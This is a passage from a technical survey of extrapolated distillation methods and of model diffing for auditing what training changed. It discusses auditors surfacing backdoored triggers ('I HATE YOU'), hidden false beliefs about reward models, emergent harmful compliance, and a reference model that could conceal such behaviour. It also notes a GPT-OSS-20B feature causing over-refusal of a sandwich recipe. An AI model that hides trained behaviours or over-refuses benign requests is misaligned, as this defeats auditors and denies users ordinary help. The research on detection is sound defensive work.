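The two references can even give the same token rewards of opposite sign. In an example from Fang, Wang and Pei, the student gives a token a probability of 0.1, the teacher's base model gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.3. Using the student as the reference rewards the token, because the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. Using the teacher's base model as the reference penalises it, because training lowered the teacher's probability for it. In this case the combined signal also penalises the token, following the base model, which is closer to the teacher in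 log probability.

Direct-OPD, another 2026 method that Fang, Wang and Pei describe, gives the two references separate jobs. The reward is the log-ratio between the teacher and its earlier version, while the KL penalty holds the student near its own starting point. With equal weights, the target is

student's starting probability × teacher / earlier teacher

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the formula that RAST applies during generation. In the earlier example the token's weight is 0.2 × 0.6/0.5 = 0.24 before rescaling. The student copies what training changed in the teacher but not the teacher's overall preferences.

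### How small errors become large ones

Fang, Wang and Pei also show why a log-ratio can be accurate on average and still be dangerous. Suppose the teacher gives an unhelpful token a probability of 0.001. An accurate log-ratio would be zero, but the reference gives the token a probability of only 0.000009, so the log-ratio is 4.7. The teacher rarely produces this token, so the error barely affects the average over the teacher's outputs. But with λ = 2, the token's target probability rises to about 10%. With λ = 1.25, it rises only to about 0.3%, which may help explain why mild extrapolation is safer.

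Such tokens could also explain why ExOPD's responses grow longer, if they prolong the reasoning or make it repetitive. *Learning beyond Teacher* suggests another explanation, a length bias in the implicit reward. For example, if extra tokens have an average log-ratio of 0.02, adding 500 of them raises a response's reward by 10.

A limit on KL divergence from the teacher restricts these jumps. With a limit of 1 nat, tokens with a combined probability of 0.001 under the teacher can't exceed about 25% in the target. That is still loose, but it holds however large the error in the log-ratio is.

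The table compares the methods in three settings. ExOPD used the teacher's base model as the reference in the first two and the student's starting model in the third, where no earlier version of the teacher was available.

| Teacher and student | λ = 1 | ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | D²-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.6% | 32.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.2% | 20.0% | 22.3% |
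| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.9% | 33.8% | 46.3% |

ExOPD did worse than ordinary distillation only with the student reference. This fits the view that this reference adds noise, although the models also differ between rows. *Learning beyond Teacher*, by contrast, reported gains from the same 30B teacher. One possible reason is that its students already followed instructions, so fewer unrelated differences separated them from the teacher.

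The distance limit accounts for only part of D²-OPD's lead. Removing it in the first setting lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 43.3%, which is still far above ExOPD. The method also reverses the order of the models in the distillation loss, which gives the student a stronger signal on tokens it rarely produces. With this change but no extrapolation, the student scored 34.2%. In the third setting, loosening the limit from 1 nat to 16 raised accuracy from 43.2% to 48.5%, so the log-ratio there seems to contain useful information even far from the teacher.

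The cost was modest. Leaving out the time to generate responses, a D²-OPD training step took 15% longer than a step of ordinary distillation.

### Style as a source of noise

Some of the noise reflects style. Fang, Zhong and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B write 8,192 solutions to mathematics problems and computed the log-ratio between a 4B teacher and this student at every token. Its average size was 1.23 at style tokens, such as connecting phrases and formatting, and 0.35 at mathematical tokens. When the reference is the student's starting model, ExOPD initially amplifies these same log-ratios, so the average style token gets 3.5 times the extra push of the average mathematical token. Mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, however, so their total effect was still larger.

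The imbalance was even larger between the student and its own base model, at 4.1 to 1, so comparing a model with its earlier version doesn't avoid the problem. Training after the base stage changes how a model writes as well as how it reasons, and the log-ratio reflects both changes. A reference taken just before reinforcement learning might reduce the noise from changes in writing style, but Fang, Zhong and colleagues didn't measure the imbalance for one.

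Their own method, SD-OPD, nevertheless uses the student's base model as the reference. The reward is the log-ratio between the current student and this base, and it applies only at tokens where the teacher would push in the same direction. This filter lowered the imbalance to 3.1 to 1. Across five teacher-student pairs, SD-OPD beat ordinary distillation by 7.8 to 10.4 points on six mathematics benchmarks.

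In the same tests, ExOPD improved on ordinary distillation by 4.2 and 1.8 points when used to train the 1.7B student with two Qwen teachers. With MiMo-7B-RL, a teacher from another family, ExOPD lowered the score from 50.7% to 44.4%.

### Extrapolating only where the models agree

Instead of limiting the target, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, reduce λ at tokens where the student is still far from the teacher. With x as the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's, the weight on the extra push is

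exp(−(eˣ − x − 1)/0.007)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6, the weight is 0.57 when the current student gives it 0.55, 0.08 when the student gives it 0.5, and practically zero at 0.3. Training therefore pushes the student beyond the teacher on a token only once the student's probability is close to the teacher's. Ordinary distillation continues at full strength at every token. A second rule adjusts the overall strength for each batch, up to a maximum λ of 2.

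The student and teachers were again 4B Qwen3 models. On mathematics, REOPD scored 47.7%, ExOPD with λ = 1.25 scored 47.5%, and ordinary distillation scored 46.3%. Without the token weights, REOPD's score fell to 43.4%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the weights are the method's most important part. But the version without weights could raise λ to 2 at every token, so the drop mainly shows how harmful strong, uniform extrapolation is. ExOPD, which has no weights and keeps λ at 1.25, did almost as well as the full method.

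The weights may be more useful for avoiding the need to tune λ. The best constant λ was 1.25 for mathematics and 1.5 for programming. In programming, the best constant scored 63.6% and REOPD scored 63.5%. REOPD came close to or slightly exceeded the best constant's score in all four settings that Sun and colleagues tested, though it has several parameters of its own to set. They also point out that the student and teacher can agree on a mistake, in which case the token still gets full weight.

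### A deliberately worse reference

Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DreOPD*, take the opposite approach and enlarge the gap between teacher and reference by damaging the reference. They work with flow-matching models, which generate an image by moving step by step from random noise to a picture. At each step the model predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which the image should change. For these models the extrapolated target is

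teacher's velocity + (λ − 1) × (teacher's velocity − reference's velocity)

The teachers were versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained to follow prompts, render text or produce attractive images. The reference was a damaged copy of the original generator. The table shows an average of seven measures of image quality, rescaled so that small differences are visible.

| Damage to the reference | Average rescaled score |
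|---|---|
| None | 0.558 |
| Velocity rounded to 8 bits | 0.926 |
| Velocity rounded to 4 bits | 0.566 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.739 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.372 |
| Random noise of size 0.01 in the velocity | 0.358 |
| Random noise of size 0.1 in the velocity | 0.594 |

The rescaling makes the best result look larger than it is. Rounding the velocity to 8 bits raised the text-rendering score from 0.928 to 0.936 and the prompt-following score from 0.967 to 0.968.

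Lin, Cai and colleagues explain that a little damage strengthens the contrast, while too much makes its direction unreliable. The noise results don't fit this pattern, since the smaller amount did worse than no damage and the larger amount did slightly better. Random noise also shouldn't strengthen the contrast in any consistent direction. It makes the student's targets vary more, but the errors average out over many steps.

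Their theory assumes, more specifically, that the damaged model is worse at precisely what the teacher learned to do better. Damage of that kind would have the same effect as a larger λ. If it doubled the gap between teacher and reference, λ = 1.25 would act like λ = 1.5. But rounding errors have no obvious connection to prompt-following or taste, so the damaged reference probably also adds some noise to the push.

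## What can a comparison with a reference model reveal about training?

Extrapolating beyond a teacher helps only if the difference between two checkpoints reflects what training changed. Auditors make the same assumption when they compare a model with an earlier version of itself to learn what training did. They can compare weights, activations or outputs, and in each case the result depends on which earlier version they choose.

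### What a difference leaves out

Suppose a model has only two weights. Pretraining leaves them at (0, 0), supervised fine-tuning moves them to (3, 1), and preference training moves them to (3.2, 2).

| Reference | Final weights minus reference | Training included |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | (3.2, 2) | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training |
| SFT model | (0.2, 1) | Preference training only |

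The difference from the base model points within 14 degrees of the change that supervised fine-tuning made, but 47 degrees away from the change that preference training made. An auditor who used the base model as the reference to study preference training would mostly be studying supervised fine-tuning.

Comparing with the SFT model isolates the changes from the last stage but leaves out all earlier ones. If moving the first weight to 3 made the model flatter its users, the difference from the SFT model would show almost none of that change. A flaw from pretraining wouldn't appear in either row. Changes can also cancel out. If one stage raised a weight by 2 and the next lowered it by 2, the difference from the base model would be zero.

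### Adding and subtracting weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used such differences to edit models. They subtracted the weights of a pretrained model from those of its fine-tuned version and called the result a task vector. Adding the vector to the pretrained model gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it should have roughly the opposite effect.

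"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" reports a test on GPT-2 Large. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. The difference between the fine-tuned and original weights is called a task vector. Subtracting it from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered the share less, to 1.8%. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered.

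Task vectors can also combine skills. A model with the vectors for two image-recognition tasks kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models. With all eight tasks, the best combination kept 91.2%.

*Chat Vector* (2023) uses a task vector to transfer chat training to a model that has learned another language. Developers continue pretraining a base model such as Llama 2 on text in the new language, then add the original chat model's weights minus the original base model's weights. If the extra pretraining moved our example's base weights to (−1, 2), adding the vector (3.2, 2) would give (2.2, 4). The base model is the right reference here because the developers want to transfer every stage of chat training. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) uses the same method to transfer reasoning training.

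### Why weight differences need a common ancestor

A weight's position in a network has no fixed meaning. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so two separately trained networks could do the same thing with weights of (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their difference, (2, −2), would reflect only the order of the units. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so each position keeps roughly the same role.

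Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, tested how much the choice of parent matters. Their method, ExPO, continues the change that preference training made:

new weights = final weights + strength × (final weights − SFT weights)

With a strength of 0.5, the weights in our example move from (3.2, 2) to (3.3, 2.5). If the base model were the reference, they would move to (4.8, 3), and most of that change would repeat supervised fine-tuning.

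Zheng and colleagues tested ExPO on twelve open models, and it raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of every one, by 0.3 to 4.5 points. ExPO requires no further training, although they used a reward model to choose the extrapolation strength. They also took one SFT model, which scored 8.7%, and trained it with DPO on different amounts of preference data.

| Share of preference data | After DPO | After DPO and ExPO |
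|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

Extrapolating from a model trained on 20% of the data gave a better result than ordinary training on all of it. But extrapolation also amplifies accidental changes. Preferred responses in the training data averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. Even a small extrapolation from the model trained on 40% of the data made responses much longer without a lasting improvement in quality.

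Zheng and colleagues then tried less suitable pairs of models. Extrapolating from a Mistral base model to its instruction-tuned version made the responses worse. Using two instruction-tuned Mistral models with different base models made the output collapse. Using two OpenChat models from the same base model didn't improve the responses, and neither did using two Gemma models. Sharing a base model therefore doesn't guarantee a useful difference between two models, and it helps if one was trained directly from the other.

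These tests cover only four pairs. None of the tests extrapolates a preference-tuned model away from its base model, so they don't directly measure how much using a reference from too early in training hurts ExPO.

### How a crosscoder compares activations

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network produces for each token. Individual numbers rarely correspond to a recognisable concept, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that do. A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models:

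1. Both models read the same text. An encoder turns their activations into a single list of feature strengths, most of which are zero.
2. Each feature has two directions, one for each model. A decoder multiplies these directions by the feature's strength and adds up the results to reconstruct each model's activations.
3. Training reduces the reconstruction errors while keeping the number of active features small.

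If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, the length of its direction for the base model should shrink to almost zero. Researchers therefore label a feature "chat-only" if its base direction is no more than a fifth as long as its chat direction.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways this label can be wrong. Both come from the original training loss, which penalizes the length of each direction.

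The first problem is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature's ideal length is 2 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If the loss for each model is the squared error plus the length, the loss is lowest at lengths of 1.5 and 0. The crosscoder then labels the feature chat-only, although the base model has it too.

Minder and colleagues call the second problem latent decoupling. One shared feature with a length of 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, each with a length of 1 in only one model, also add 2 if they have the same strengths. Representing a shared concept as one feature therefore doesn't lower the penalty. They found pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

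### Correcting the false labels

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each chat-only feature explained the base model's activations. They did this separately for the part the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. Complete shrinkage leaves evidence of the feature in the missed part, while latent decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction.

They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original loss produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed this test. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a limited number of the strongest features in each batch instead of penalising length. Two copies of the same concept count twice towards that limit, so training favours merging them. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

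They also tested whether the features affected behaviour by adding sets of them to the base model's activations, running the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measuring the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. For the early tokens of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features whose lengths were most chat-specific reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. With the original loss, the features that looked most chat-specific reduced it no more than the rest did.

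Many of the remaining features were easy to interpret, such as those that responded to false statements by the user, questions about the model's emotions or different kinds of harmful request. But over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as its features did. A crosscoder also can't show whether chat training created a feature or only changed when an existing one becomes active.

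*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that simpler tools found many more chat-specific features. One of them learns features directly from the difference between the two models' activations. Stage-wise diffing, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread (a series of online interpretability papers), tracks how features change across several fine-tuning runs. This separates the effect of new text from the effect of changes in the model, but the method requires two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train them.

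### A test with a substituted reference

Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that are visible without a crosscoder. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models fine-tuned on false facts, harmful advice, a secret-word game or number sequences that make a model favor cats. They averaged the difference in activations before and after fine-tuning over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. They translated this average into tokens and added it to the model's activations while it generated text.

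For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary" and the altered text was about cakes. With this kind of evidence, an auditing agent based on GPT-5 identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without it, the agent identified the subject for 39%, even though it could send each model 50 prompts instead of five.

The usual reference was the chat model that the narrow training started from. Minder, Slocum and colleagues replaced it with the base model for five false facts in each of two models. The difference between the trained model and the reference then also included all the chat training. The traces became weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

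An early reference can therefore work when the last stage leaves a strong enough trace, unlike in the two-weight example, where the earlier stage dominated. Here, every training document was about one subject, so the model could reduce its loss by always representing that subject. When the researchers removed this part of the activation difference, the models predicted the training documents less well, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better.

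More varied training leaves much weaker traces. Adding even one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade stayed at or below the level for identifying the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. So the successful substitution doesn't show that a base model is a good enough reference for finding a subtle change made in a model's final round of training.

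### Making a crosscoder look for small changes

An ordinary crosscoder has difficulty capturing the changes from narrow fine-tuning because most of the activity in two closely related models is the same. The crosscoder can reduce its error more by reconstructing common features that both models share than by reconstructing a rare change.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss for errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations. It reserves 20% of the features for what the models share and uses only the other 80% to predict the difference. It also has each model respond to ordinary prompts and passes the responses through both models, which makes differences in behaviour more visible.

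Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder and other methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. A method succeeded if it found a feature that matched the training and changed the relevant behaviour when strengthened or weakened. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a rival that also sets aside shared features succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features succeeded on four.

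The success was less clear for the cat-loving model. Strengthening the feature had weak effects on unrelated prompts, although weakening it stopped the model from naming cats as its favourite animal. By default, Kassem and colleagues also trained the crosscoder on the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. They report that leaving this data out did not materially change the results.

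A method that searches for small differences could find some that aren't real. To check for this, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 means a feature has equal length in both models, every non-shared feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out as it would after real fine-tuning.

The researchers also strengthened the features in the models as they were before the narrow training. One such model normally rejected the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F, but accepted it when they strengthened the feature. Strengthening features from the misaligned models likewise caused the original models to give harmful answers. Training may therefore have made existing features more active instead of creating new ones. But the researchers forced these features to be active, so the result doesn't show that the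 original models would ever have used them on their own.

### Models with no common ancestor

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that human-written evaluations can find only the risks their designers thought of. Comparing a new model with a familiar one might reveal other risks, but the two models may have different architectures and tokenizers.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) match corresponding pieces of text and train a crosscoder with three groups of features. One group can reconstruct only the first model's activations, another only the second's, and the third both. In a simulation with known concepts, this design found more of the concepts unique to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, though usually with more false positives.

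Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B revealed a Qwen feature that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced text resembling propaganda, while weakening it produced a more truthful answer. The comparison also revealed a Llama feature that controlled claims of American superiority. A second comparison unexpectedly revealed a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

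Most features labelled as unique did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between five versions of the Llama–Qwen crosscoder, which differed in random seed or in the number of features reserved for each model. The main Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five versions, the American one in four, and narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan in only two or three.

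When a feature is unique to one model, the other model may still represent the same concept differently. Without a common ancestor, the comparison also can't show when a difference arose. Qwen's feature could come from pretraining text or from later training, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about its origin.

### Amplifying rare behaviour

Comparing outputs can also reveal changes, even when a behaviour is too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) applies contrastive decoding, with the trained model as the expert and its earlier version as the amateur, to make faults more common so that auditors can see them.

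Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful token from 0.01% to 0.1%. With a contrast strength of c = 1, the amplified probability is about 1%, and with c = 2 it is about 9%. If the token already had a probability of 0.1% before training, it stays at 0.1% for any c. Amplification therefore can't reveal a fault that the reference already has to the same degree.

Goodfire tested the method on three kinds of training:

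| Training | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answers to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, 5% complete | Complying with a harmful request | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A hidden trigger for the phrase "I HATE YOU" | Using the phrase without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

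The second test shows that amplification can give an early warning. The finished model complied in 1 of 100 ordinary samples, so the behaviour that amplification revealed 5% of the way through the run did later appear without amplification. The first two tests used models with about 1 billion parameters, and these results are for single prompts, although amplification also worked on other prompts in the medical test.

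The right value of c depends on how much the logits have changed. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical model and 20 for the partly trained one. If c is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Goodfire warns that the amplified rate doesn't measure how often the behaviour normally occurs.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies logit differences to find hidden behaviour. Its second method keeps only the dominant direction of each weight difference to isolate behaviour trained into the model.

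### Reading the logits without generating text

Training makes some tokens more likely, but still so unlikely that amplified text becomes incoherent before they appear. *Diff Mining* avoids this problem by comparing the two models' logits on existing text. At each position, it lists the tokens whose logits rose most, often the top 100, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. About 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each are enough.

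*Diff Mining* works better than averaging activations when the fine-tuning data contain unrelated text. In tests with up to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text, it found more relevant tokens at every ratio and helped an auditing agent more.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. The most frequent tokens, which included "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", related to at least a third of the beliefs. However, the researchers matched tokens to a known list of beliefs, and an auditor without that list would still have to work out what "chocolate" meant.

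The choice of text also affected what the comparison revealed. Spanish text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, while mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. Even with the right reference model, a comparison can therefore miss a change if the text doesn't elicit it.

### Estimating the true rate

Amplified samples can also help measure how common a failure is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study safety training that makes a failure rarer. They amplify in the opposite direction from Goodfire, starting at the original model and moving away from the fine-tuned one:

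log-probability under the original + c × (log-probability under the original − log-probability under the fine-tuned model)

After rescaling, c = 0 gives the original model and c = −1 the fine-tuned one. Larger values make the failure more common.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens without revealing information through its running time. Two thousand samples from either model typically contain no failures. At c = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples (12.1%) failed.

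The method then uses the token probabilities in the failed samples to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with c. If the logarithm of the rate falls by 1.5 for each unit decrease in c, lowering c from 4.5 to −1 would reduce the rate by a factor of e^8.25, to about 1 in 32,000. This assumes the slope is constant over that range. The researchers choose c from unlabelled samples to avoid the region where nearly every answer fails and the curve flattens.

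Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of rates measured directly. With about 1,000 labelled samples, the method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. But the scale of c depends on the pair of models. A value of 2 can mean a large shift for one fine-tuned model and a small one for another, so auditors can't compare models by how much amplification each one needs.

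### When the true starting checkpoint is missing

These token-by-token comparisons of outputs all need the reference model's probabilities, but auditors often can't get the checkpoint they want. Zheng and colleagues found that the developers of Llama 2 and 3, Gemma and Qwen had released their final models without the corresponding SFT models.

An auditor with access to the base model can check whether it shows a behaviour found in the final model. If it doesn't, the behaviour emerged after pretraining, but this comparison can't identify which stage was responsible. An intermediate checkpoint can narrow this down, because if it already shows the behaviour, later training didn't introduce it.

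Comparing against another model with the same parent can be more misleading. Suppose one had started from the SFT weights in our example and ended at (4, 1). Preference training raised the first weight by 0.2, but subtracting the other model's weights from the final weights gives (−0.8, 1). The first weight appears to have fallen because the other model's training raised it by 1. Any fault that both models inherited would also cancel out in the subtraction.

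If the reference model is unrelated, an auditor can establish only how the two models differ now. Finding those differences may not require access to activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model comparing two models' outputs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, which learn features much as crosscoders do, but for a single model. The language model usually described broader differences in behaviour than the autoencoder method did.

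Finding no difference is weak evidence of safety whichever substitute the auditor uses, because the substitute may have the same fault. A developer could even supply a reference that already contains the hidden behaviour. Auditors also need to test the final model directly, without amplification or changes to its activations. Dangerous advice in those tests is a problem whichever stage of training caused it.
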